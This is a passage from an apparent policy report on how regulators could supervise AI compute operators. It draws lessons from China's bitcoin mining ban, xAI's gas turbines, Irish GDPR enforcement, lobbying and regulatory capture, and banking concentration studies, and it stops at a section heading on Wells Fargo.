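CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports that many governments now insist on full operational control, and some on majority local ownership. American companies have responded with "sovereign" cloud services, which Stanford HAI finds can increase domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers instead of removing it. Local ownership would give the host state authority over the company as well as its local buildings, but it would also divide the world's compute among more operators.

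### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021. The industry relies on warehouses of specialised chips, as AI does, though no government has yet ordered a large AI industry to leave. Bitcoin miners run machines that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and they earn new coins when they win. On 21 May, a committee of the State Council called for a crackdown on mining. Provinces began closing mines within weeks, and in September the central government made the ban explicit nationwide.

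The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge, estimated China's share of the world's bitcoin computing power before and after the ban.

| Date | China's estimated share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | About 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

China's share had been falling before the ban, so the crackdown doesn't explain the whole decline. Mining in China also continued through the two months when it seemed to have stopped. Cambridge located miners by the internet addresses they used to connect to a few large mining pools, which combine many miners' work, and miners could disguise those addresses. Its researchers thought covert miners had probably hidden their location at first and become less careful by September.

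The closures were real, however. The bitcoin network's total computing power, which anyone can estimate from how fast miners solve the puzzles, fell by about half between May and early July, and false addresses could not have caused that drop. The total recovered by the end of the year as machines started up elsewhere, mainly in the United States, Kazakhstan and Russia.

Publicly listed companies left openly. Bit Digital moved its machines to North America. BIT Mining began sending some of its machines to Kazakhstan after a utility cut the power to its data centre in Sichuan. Another large miner, BTC.TOP, suspended its business in China. The miners who hid tended to use small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the main grid, according to Cambridge. One told CNBC that he had split his equipment across several sites so that none would stand out. Four years later, China still had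 about 14% of the world's mining, according to Hashrate Index figures reported by Reuters.

This pattern only indirectly supports the idea that larger operators are easier to find, because Cambridge didn't publish shares by size of operator. It also shows that a fixed site matters little when the equipment is portable. Mining machines work separately and need little internet capacity, so owners could pack them up and plug them in again abroad. Chips for training a large AI model need fast connections to each other and elaborate cooling, which makes a large cluster slower to move and harder to hide. A covert operator running already trained models on a few racks could move and hide its equipment more easily.

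China was also trying to end mining altogether, so miners had nothing to gain by staying visible. A compute operator, by contrast, can keep its business if it agrees to check its customers.

### xAI's gas turbines

A company can also build before the authorities have decided whether it needs permission. xAI, now part of SpaceX, began building its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in spring 2024 and had it running by that summer. The site had a capacity of 150 megawatts but at first only an 8-megawatt grid connection, according to Data Center Dynamics. xAI used gas turbines to supply the rest.

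xAI ran as many as 35 turbines without an air permit, according to *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines* (Wittenberg, 2025). County officials maintained that the turbines didn't need one, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. In July 2025, about a year after the data centre opened, the county issued a permit for 15 turbines.

xAI then put turbines for a second data centre, Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's environmental regulator told the company that they would be exempt from permits as temporary, mobile equipment because they sat on trailers. Each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

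The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups enforce pollution rules. It counted at least 27 turbines. By June there were 57, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The same article reports that the Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and a Pentagon official had asked the court to dismiss the case. The governor cited about $20 billion of xAI investment in the state, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. That investment made the site hard for xAI to abandon, but it also made the state reluctant to risk losing the site.

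In October, Judge Debra Brown let the federal government join the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's Mississippi gas turbines but rejected its claim that it could end the suit on its own (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). On 30 October she refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit, ruling that the turbines weren't exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's view didn't bind the court (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). She has not yet decided whether xAI is liable or what it must pay. SpaceX planned to keep its unpermitted turbines until July 2027 (Begeek, *SpaceX repousse la fin des turbines controversées jusqu’en 2027*, 2026).

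The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $3.4 million a day if the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately. Anthropic's deal to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 is worth up to $41 million a day, so even the full penalty would cost much less than leaving the chips idle while waiting for a permit. An order to install pollution controls or switch off the turbines could cost xAI more, and it can't easily move the data centre to avoid such an order.

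### Choosing a regulator in Ireland

A company that needs a legal presence in the EU can still choose the country. Under the GDPR, the data protection authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads most cross-border cases against it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple all chose Ireland, partly for its low corporate taxes. The regulator of a country of about five million people therefore became responsible for overseeing much of the industry's handling of personal data across the EU, which has about 450 million residents.

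Other countries' authorities complained for years that Ireland was slow and lenient. They can object to a draft decision, and if the authorities can't agree, a board of all the national authorities settles the dispute. Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp, which Meta owns, €30–50 million in a case about transparency. After the board intervened, the fine was €225 million. Ireland proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of European data to the United States, but the board's decision led to one of €1.2 billion in 2023.

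Leniency may not be the whole explanation, because the Irish authority had few staff for such complicated cases and has since imposed more than €4 billion in fines, more than any other country's authority, though appeals have delayed most of the payments. But Ireland also had a financial reason for caution, since its ten largest corporate taxpayers supply more than half of its corporation tax.

Compute operators could create the same bottleneck, because the NIS2 cybersecurity directive also gives authority to the country of a company's main EU establishment. Even if a hyperscaler has a building in Frankfurt, a country other than Germany may lead its supervision.

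The EU has responded by setting deadlines for cross-border GDPR investigations, which will apply from April 2027, and by making the Commission directly responsible for enforcement in newer laws, including the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. A single European supervisor for compute would likewise prevent operators from choosing the most lenient country.

### When the home government objects

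Even a determined host state may face pressure from the operator's home government. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he thought were unfair to American companies. That June he broke off trade talks with Canada because of its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

The EU held out longer, fining Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, Google €2.95 billion in September and X €120 million in December. The US trade representative responded in December by naming European companies that could face restrictions in America, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the country. In February 2026, the trade representative listed discrimination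 against American technology companies among the likely subjects of new trade investigations.

The EU kept its laws, so the threats didn't give American companies immunity. The threats may still have delayed decisions or reduced fines. According to news reports in September 2025, the EU's trade commissioner held up the Google fine for several days because of tariff negotiations.

A small operator is less likely to get this kind of help, because few governments would start a trade dispute over a company with one building. For a large American operator, the help could include limits on chip exports. In August 2025, Trump threatened to restrict exports of American chips to countries that kept digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. Most of those countries would need the chips to build their own data centres.

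## How large firms resist regulation

A large operator can pressure regulators directly as well as through its home government. It can hire lobbyists, pay for election campaigns and offer inspectors better jobs, and it knows far more about its data centres than any official. If a regulator oversees only five companies, those five may be strong enough to change its rules. In the extreme case, which economists call regulatory capture, the regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public.

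### Why a few firms organise easily

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often beat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost N equal operators a total of L a year, and a lobbying campaign costing K would defeat it. A single operator gains by paying for the whole campaign if

K < L / N

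Suppose a rule would cost the industry $1 billion and blocking it would cost $20 million. If there were five equal-sized operators, each would stand to lose $200 million, so any of them would be willing to pay the $20 million alone. If there were 500, each would stand to lose only $2 million, so none would pay alone. They could split the bill at $40,000 each, but every operator would do better by letting the others pay. Members of the public have even less incentive to pay to defend the rule, since a benefit of $1 billion a year to Americans would be about $3 per person.

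The cut-off in this example is 50 firms, so ten operators would resist the rule about as readily as five. Olson also pointed out that a large member may pay for something that benefits the whole group, so one very large firm's lobbying can benefit hundreds of small ones.

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want to be regulated, because a government can keep out competitors in ways a company can't. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were taking business from the railways. Limits tended to be higher in states where farms used many lorries, and in states where railway freight travelled long distances, so lorries threatened it less.

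Stigler's theory suggests that hyperscalers might support an expensive licence if it hurt neoclouds more. A regulator could miss this kind of capture, because the remaining companies would have excellent compliance records.

### What inspectors can't see or can't shut down

Inspectors often depend on the company for the information they need to judge it. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. US telephone regulators similarly struggled to establish the Bell System's true costs.

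Regulators can't always rely on independent experts to check claims about AI. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) notes that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the most advanced models.

The gap would still have to be very wide to cancel the advantage of having few firms to watch. In the earlier example, the regulator could inspect each of five operators four times a year, or 4% of 500 operators once a year. Suppose inspectors find a violation 90% of the time at a small operator but only 20% of the time at a large one, and that repeat visits to the large operator reveal nothing the first visit missed. The regulator would catch the large operator 20% of the time and a small one 3.6% of the time. But if only the operator's own engineers could recognise the violation, more visits would not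 help. The regulator would need informants or direct access to the operator's systems.

A regulator that finds a violation may hesitate to impose its heaviest penalty, as prosecutors have with the largest banks. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* that a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing. Closing a provider would cause similar disruption for longer.

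Narrower orders avoid much of this problem. A regulator could halt a training run, or forbid an operator from installing more chips, without interrupting services that hospitals use. It would have more trouble shutting down chips that run finished models for hospitals and banks.

### Lobbying and election money

Large technology companies spend steadily on lobbying in Washington, and AI developers are catching up. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report, gives these figures for the first half of 2026.

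| Company | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | Compared with earlier spending |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Roughly unchanged |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Roughly unchanged |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

The companies lobbied to limit regulation and to influence rules on data centres and the control of advanced models. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links that quarter's jump in AI lobbying to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of more regulation.

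Anthropic spent more than half as much on lobbying as Google, although it rents nearly all its chips. Splitting up the compute operators would therefore leave much of the lobbying in place, because there would still be only a few big developers.

Lobbying budgets show how hard companies are trying, but not whether they succeed. Their record on four recent American measures is mixed.

| Measure | Positions | Outcome |
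|---|---|---|
| Export rule of January 2025, including security conditions for data centres abroad | Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia objected | The Commerce Department announced its repeal in May 2025 |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, proposed in Congress in 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly lobbied for it; Anthropic's chief executive opposed it | The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws |
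| California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans | Anthropic supported it; trade groups for technology companies opposed it | Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act, with similar duties | Technology trade groups opposed it | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, after changes that brought it closer to California's law |

Operators had the most success lobbying against the export rule, which affected them most directly and which few voters had heard of. President Biden's successor might have repealed it even without their lobbying, because Biden's administration issued it a week before he left office and several allied governments also disliked it.

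California drew less attention when it dropped its proposed duties on compute operators. A 2024 bill would have required operators to check their customers. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, regulates developers and leaves out the customer checks.

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, got much of its early money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own groups. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports regulation.

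Cryptocurrency and AI groups spent $250 million on the 2026 midterms, White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. By the morning after the election, their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been decided. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The AI groups' biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, also failed, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) found that opposition to data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress.

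The money may still have been useful despite the defeats. Most of the races were in safe seats, where a donation can't change the result but may earn a hearing from the winner. But the election suggests that money has less influence once voters care about an issue. Anthropic's donation also shows a weakness in applying Olson's logic to AI, because a few large companies can organise easily only if they want the same thing.

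### Inspectors' next jobs

Companies can also influence a regulator by hiring its staff. An official who hopes to work for a bank might go easy on it, which economists call a quid pro quo. Officials might instead favour strict or complicated rules, because banks will then pay more for people who understand them.

David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi tested these explanations in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), using the published CVs of people who had worked for US banking regulators. If leniency led to jobs, more officials should have left for the private sector when enforcement was light. Instead, more left when enforcement was intense. That fits the second explanation better, since banks under pressure need people who know the rules.

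The study can't rule out individual favours, because it compares staff movements with enforcement across whole states and doesn't show how each official treated a future employer. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied individual US patent examiners in a 2018 paper and found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

The risk is probably higher in a concentrated industry. A specialist in very large AI clusters would have perhaps five obvious employers outside government, and could lose a fifth of those opportunities by offending one.

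### Small firms organise too

The history of American savings and loan associations suggests that hundreds of small operators could resist a regulator more easily than Olson's logic implies. The US had about 4,000 federally insured savings and loans in 1980, and for half a century they had operated under a system that their trade association helped to design.

The association, the US League of Savings Institutions, blamed many of the failures of the Great Depression on examiners who had too much freedom to judge what lenders' assets were worth. According to Kandrac and Schlusche, its lobbying produced a system in which examiners could check a lender's accounts against the rules but couldn't judge the value of its loans, ask for corrections or make it set money aside for bad debts. Separate supervisors did have discretion, but they worked for regional banks that the lenders owned. The two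 groups communicated poorly and were sometimes hostile to each other.

These arrangements lasted into the 1980s, when hundreds of savings and loans failed. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. High interest rates and looser investment rules also contributed to the failures, but examiners who couldn't question the value of a loan would have struggled to stop reckless lending.

Olson explained that large groups can organise through a trade association, which offers its members useful services and spends part of their fees on lobbying. Small firms can also have political advantages that big ones lack. The savings and loans had offices across the country and a popular purpose, helping people buy homes. In 2010, thousands of car dealers persuaded Congress to exempt most of them from oversight by the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

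Small compute operators have also organised, through the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which fought the Commerce Department's stalled proposal for customer checks. But data centres are much less popular than home loans, so small operators might get less sympathy from voters.

### Safeguards against capture

Governments can make regulators harder to influence, but each of the usual safeguards has a weakness.

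Independent funding stops companies from attacking a regulator through its budget. Fannie Mae, one of two giant companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages, tried such an attack in 2004 while its regulator was investigating its accounts. Congress had to approve the regulator's spending each year, and the regulator later reported that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had sought a law cutting the agency's budget until its director was replaced. Since 2008, a successor agency has collected fees from the companies without needing Congress's approval.

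Fees can also make a regulator dependent on a company if that company can switch to another regulator. Washington Mutual supplied up to 15% of the income of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, before the bank failed in 2008. A compute regulator could avoid this by charging every operator a compulsory fee per chip.

The best evidence that companies shouldn't pay their own inspectors comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers tested these changes together, so the experiment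 doesn't show how much each contributed.

Rotation gives inspectors less time to grow close to a company. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied US banks whose federal and state regulators took turns examining them on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners, and Kandrac and Schlusche note that banks took corrective action when the stricter regulator's turn came. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the state examiners' leniency mostly to concern for local economies, and found no sign that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Rotation also wastes expertise, which would be a serious loss if a small team had spent years learning how Google's data centres work.

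Publishing findings makes it harder for a regulator to hide lenient treatment, and it can deter other companies. A 2020 study by Matthew Johnson found that one press release about serious safety violations at an American workplace improved compliance at nearby workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. A compute regulator would have to keep some findings secret to protect customers and security. With only five operators, there would also be few other companies to deter.

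Having several regulators helps if each can act when the others don't, but it can backfire if companies choose among them. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which also oversaw the insurer AIG. By the end of 2008, Bank of America had taken over the failing Countrywide and the government had rescued AIG. Congress later abolished the office.

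### Britain's cloud inquiry

A competition authority may want to break up the concentration that makes supervision cheaper. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (July 2025) that competition in cloud services wasn't working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure, while Google had 5–10%. Amazon and Microsoft had also earned well above their cost of capital for years. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year, partly because of fees for moving data and technical differences between clouds. If prices were 5% too high, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year.

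The inquiry recommended investigating whether to give Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status," which would allow the CMA to impose binding rules on them. It considered its recommendations the only effective way to deal fully with the problems. In March 2026 the CMA's board accepted voluntary steps instead, as the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) sets out. The two companies promised to drop data fees for customers who leave, reduce them for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centres to each other's and Google's. The board did open an investigation into Microsoft's business software.

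Some critics saw this as a sign of the companies' influence. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, used to be an Amazon executive, and the government had told the authority to support economic growth. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports wider concern about the authority's independence. But Gurr took no part in the decision, and Kip Meek, the inquiry's former chair, told The Stack it was "a perfectly sensible and pragmatic approach." Voluntary steps can also take effect sooner than binding rules.

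By October, AWS and Microsoft had dropped the leaving fees and begun connecting their data centres to Google's, according to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026). The CMA wanted them to make it easier to manage users and move software across clouds. On 19 November it asked cloud developers for evidence on these issues, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It plans another update in spring 2027 and hasn't ruled out a full investigation.

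The fees for moving data out may not have mattered much. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, cite an estimate that these fees make up less than 1% of a customer's yearly cloud bill. They put more of the blame on how providers bundle products and license software.

The EU has chosen binding rules for the same two companies. On 8 December 2026, the European Commission gave both companies' cloud businesses "gatekeeper" status, which makes them subject to its competition rules for large digital platforms, as its announcement *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* sets out. The companies have six months to comply, and Kirkwood notes that fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

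These cases may do little to spread out ownership of AI chips. The British inquiry found that rented AI chips had little effect on competition in ordinary cloud services, because they weren't a substitute for those services and few customers, mostly AI developers, used them.

### Regulating the cloud as infrastructure

In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali (2025) calls on Congress to regulate cloud computing as essential infrastructure. He calculates that the three largest providers have about two-thirds of the market, compared with 35% for the three largest American banks, 68% for fixed broadband companies and 63% for airlines. In a later essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he notes that governments already regulate those industries heavily. He blames the lack of political will to regulate the cloud partly on the fact that most voters never see its infrastructure.

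His six proposals would affect a compute supervisor in different ways.

| Proposal | Probable effect on supervising compute |
|---|---|
| Make Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses | The new cloud companies would no longer be checking their own parents' AI models |
| Require providers to serve customers on reasonable and equal terms | Operators would need a clear legal exception to refuse a dangerous customer |
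| Make it easy to move data and combine clouds | Customers could leave a provider that a regulator had closed, but developers could also leave an operator with strict checks |
| Designate the cloud as critical infrastructure | The government would learn more about data centres and threats to them |
| Limit foreign ownership | Little would change at first, since the largest operators are American |
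| Require customer checks | Supervisors would gain a duty to enforce at operators of every size |

Making it easier for customers to switch operators is the most useful of these measures for a regulator that wants its threats to be believable. Every operator would then need to run the same customer checks, so that a developer couldn't escape them by moving.

### When more competitors would weaken oversight

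A few more large operators would do little harm to supervision. If ten equal operators replaced five, the bank estimate implies that supervision would cost about a third more. Closing one operator would affect a tenth of the compute instead of a fifth, so a threat to close it would be more credible. The regulator could also compare more companies. If one operator insisted that a security measure was impractical, an inspector could check whether the other nine already used it.

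Competition would weaken oversight if it came from many small operators, especially if they fell below a size threshold or were in countries the regulator couldn't reach. A developer might then split a large training run across several operators without any of them noticing. The growth of neoclouds, which Hogg and Bulla welcome as a source of competition, carries this risk. Hogg and Bulla also point to Meta and SpaceX, which have started renting out computing capacity. That gives customers more choice without adding companies for the regulator to watch, because both already run some of the world's largest clusters.

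## Banking: few large banks against many small ones

Governments have supervised both large and small banks for more than a century. Some countries have a handful of banks and others have thousands, so economists can check whether concentrated banking systems get into less trouble. In the best-known study, researchers found that concentrated systems did get into less trouble, but they found no sign that easier supervision was the reason.

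### Concentration and banking crises

In theory, concentration could make banks safer or more dangerous. Banks with few rivals earn higher profits, which absorb losses and give the owners more to lose. Large banks can spread their loans over more borrowers, and supervisors have fewer banks to watch. But large banks are more complicated, and they may take bigger risks if they expect the government to rescue them. If they use their market power to charge high interest rates, their borrowers may take bigger risks too.

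*Bank Concentration and Fragility* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2007) compared 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. It measured concentration as the three largest banks' share of bank assets. This share averaged 72% and ranged from 19% in the United States to 100% in several African countries. The paper counted a crisis as systemic if the government took emergency measures such as freezing deposits, nationalised banks on a large scale or spent at least 2% of GDP on rescues, or if bad loans reached 10% of bank assets. The sample contained 47 such crises.

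They then estimated a logit model, a standard way of relating the chance of an event to several possible causes:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × concentration + other factors

P is the chance that a crisis starts in a given country and year. The other factors include economic growth, inflation and interest rates. The estimate of b was −1.95, so crises were less common where banking was more concentrated. For an otherwise average country, a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration (21 percentage points) lowered the yearly chance of a crisis by about 1 percentage point, compared with an average chance of about 4%.

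The relationship held in many checks, including one that excluded the countries of sub-Saharan Africa and another that excluded the richest economies. Because crises might reduce the number of banks, Beck and colleagues repeated the analysis using each country's concentration in 1988 and only the years that followed, and they found the same result. Crises in concentrated systems were also no more expensive than crises in less concentrated ones.

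### Three possible explanations

Beck and colleagues then tried to find out why concentration seemed to help. If concentration prevents crises by making banks easier to monitor, adding a good measure of how easy banks are to monitor to the model should push b towards zero. They applied the same logic to competition and diversification.

Weak competition didn't explain the result. Countries that refused more applications for new banks, or restricted banks' activities more tightly, had more crises, and b stayed negative after Beck and colleagues controlled for these policies.

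| Added to the model | Explanation tested | Estimate of b | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | −1.95 | Yes, at 1% |
| Average bank size | Diversification | −1.51 | Only at 10% |
| Size of the economy | Diversification | −1.38 | No |
| Bank size, a ban on foreign loans, and the two combined | Diversification | −1.65 | No |
| Number of banks | Monitoring | −2.23 | Only at 10% |
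| Number of banks and limits on their activities | Monitoring | −2.11 | Yes, at 5% |
| Main owner's share of a bank's profits | Monitoring | −3.58 | Yes, at 5% |

Beck and colleagues concluded that diversification probably explains part of the benefit, but they had no evidence that easier monitoring does. The number of banks by itself had no significant effect on crises.

They called their measures "highly imperfect," and the support for diversification is weak. Adding the size of the economy changed b by less than one standard error, which could easily be chance. Bans on foreign lending also did more harm where banks were large, contrary to their expectation that countries with small banks would be hurt most.

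A bigger problem with the monitoring test is that it doesn't account for the number of supervisors. A country with 1,000 banks and plenty of inspectors can watch its banks as closely as a country with ten banks and few inspectors. A government with few banks might also hire fewer supervisors, which would make supervision cheaper but no more effective, and the test would show no effect. The result therefore doesn't contradict the evidence from the Federal Reserve's timesheets on the cost of supervision, but it does weaken the claim that concentration improves outcomes by making supervision easier.

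Later studies disagree about whether concentration makes banking safer. In 2006, John Boyd, Gianni De Nicolò and Abu Jalal found that banks were more likely to fail in more concentrated markets, both in the rural United States and across 134 countries. In a 2009 study of 45 countries, Klaus Schaeck, Martin Čihák and Simon Wolfe found that competition made crises less likely and concentration made them more likely. Boyd, De Nicolò and Elena Loukoianova argued the same year that lists of crises mostly record when governments stepped in rather than when banks got into trouble. Three of the four criteria that Beck and colleagues used to identify crises are government responses. A government with three big banks might respond sooner, or hide the trouble for longer, than one with hundreds of small banks.

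### Canada and the United States

Canada has long had a few national banks, while the United States has had thousands of mostly local ones. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, but no Canadian bank did. From 2008 to 2012, American regulators closed 465 of the roughly 8,500 insured banks and savings institutions that existed before the crisis, while Canada again had no failures.

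Bordo, Redish and Rockoff (2015), in *Why didn't Canada have a banking crisis in 2008*, trace the difference between Canada's few large banks and the many small ones in the United States to the early nineteenth century. Canada's 1867 constitution made banking a federal responsibility, and its banks opened branches across the country. American states chartered their own banks and often stopped them from opening branches, so each bank depended on its local economy. By 2008, Canada's banks had taken over most mortgage lending and investment banking, and the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions alone supervised all of it. In the United States, much of the risk had built up in investment banks and money-market funds, and several agencies divided the oversight.

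This account depends more on how much of the activity the regulator supervised than on the number of banks. The Canadian regulator could see most of the dangerous activity because it took place inside supervised firms. A compute regulator overseeing five operators would have the same advantage only if those five did nearly all of the work it cared about.

Canada's calm in the 1930s is also hard to credit to its supervisors, because the government's first bank inspectorate dated only from the 1920s and had a tiny staff. Nationwide branches are a better explanation, because a bad harvest in one province couldn't ruin a bank that lent in all of them. The modern regulator dates from 1987. *Why the Canadian Financial System Did Well during the 2008 Credit Crisis* (University of Toronto Press, 2018) recounts that Parliament created it after several banks and trust companies failed. Two of these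 were small Alberta banks that had lent heavily to the local oil and property industries.

The same article attributes much of the difference in 2008 to housing finance. Canadian banks had to insure any mortgage worth more than 80% of the home's value, and they made far fewer loans to people with poor credit. The government did help them keep lending by buying C$69 billion of their insured mortgages.

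A comparison of two countries can prove little, as Iceland shows. Iceland also had a few dominant banks and one supervisor, but its three largest banks all collapsed in the same week of October 2008. Their combined assets were nearly ten times the size of the economy, far more than a small agency could oversee or a small government could rescue.

Canada's six largest banks hold about 90% of its banking assets, while the United States still had about 4,400 insured banks and savings institutions in late 2025.

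### How the euro area divides its banks

The euro area has both arrangements. Since 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the most important banks directly and left the others to national authorities under its oversight. It has directly supervised 112 banking groups since 1 January 2026, according to its *Significance Assessment* (2025). National authorities supervised 1,828 smaller groups, with roughly 15% of the assets, in the third quarter of 2025, according to the ECB's annual report on supervision. The groups under direct ECB supervision are therefore about 6% of the total but hold about 85% of the assets, and are on average about 90 times as large as the others.

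Banks qualify for direct ECB supervision mainly by having more than €30 billion in assets. A smaller bank also qualifies if it has assets of more than €5 billion that exceed 20% of its country's GDP, or if it is one of the three most important banks in its country. At the end of 2025, 17 of the 111 banks in the ECB's *Supervisory Banking Statistics fourth quarter 2025* (2026) had less than €30 billion. A compute regulator could likewise include operators that are small by world standards but run most of the AI chips in one country.

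Bank concentration varies widely between countries. The smaller groups hold 1.5% of bank assets in France but more than a third in Germany and Austria, where 77% of these groups are based. Across EU countries, the five largest banks' share of national bank assets ranged from 34% to 95% at the end of 2025 and averaged 69%, according to Banque de France's *EU structural financial indicators* (2026). That average is close to the five hyperscalers' 71% share of AI compute.

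Large banks, like large paper mills, have more that can go wrong than small ones. In 2025 the ECB launched 163 on-site inspections of the banks it supervises, or about three for every two banks. It also opened 77 investigations of the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. Banks had requested more than 90% of these, usually to get a new or changed model approved. Even so, inspectors found an average of 16 problems in each, almost half of them severe.

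In their 2022 working paper *Supranational Supervision*, Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig studied what changed when the ECB took over supervising some banks. They compared how much capital different banks held against loans to the same company. Banks that moved to the ECB had to hold more than those that stayed with their national supervisor, which had previously been more lenient towards larger banks. Some of the riskiest lending then shifted to smaller banks. If compute regulators watched hyperscalers more closely than neoclouds, suspicious customers would have a similar reason to move to neoclouds.

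### HSBC's settlement

In 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted to serious failures in checking its customers, the banking duty most like the one proposed for compute operators. According to the Justice Department's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, its American arm had too few compliance staff and gave Mexico its lowest risk rating for money laundering. It failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico, and criminals laundered at least $881 million of drug money through it. Other parts of the group had helped customers in countries such as Iran and Sudan get around American sanctions by removing identifying details from payments.

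HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties. The total equalled only about five weeks of the bank's pre-tax profit that year. Prosecutors filed criminal charges and agreed to drop them if HSBC met the terms of the agreement for five years under an independent monitor. They dropped the charges in 2017. HSBC also replaced almost all of its senior managers and took back bonuses from its most senior compliance officers.

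A conviction could have led regulators to withdraw the bank's American licence. *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, examines why prosecutors hadn't sought a conviction. The staff concluded that the Justice Department's leaders had overruled an internal recommendation to prosecute because they feared a "global financial disaster," according to Gulf News' *Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department*. The staff also published a letter in which Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, warned American officials of the danger to financial stability. The committee never formally adopted the report, and the staff had a political interest in criticising the Obama administration, but the attorney general had already said something similar.

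In March 2013, Eric Holder told senators that some banks had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them," according to American Banker's *Transcript*. He said he wasn't talking about HSBC. Two months later he told another committee that people had misconstrued his remarks and that "banks are not too big to jail" (Breslow 2013, *Eric Holder Backtracks Remarks on "Too Big To Jail"*).

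Prosecutors did convict a large bank the following year. BNP Paribas of France pleaded guilty to breaking American sanctions and paid almost $9 billion, after regulators had made clear that it could keep its licences. Officials were reluctant to risk closing a bank that large, but they could still punish it severely once a conviction would no longer force it to close.

### The cap on Wells Fargo

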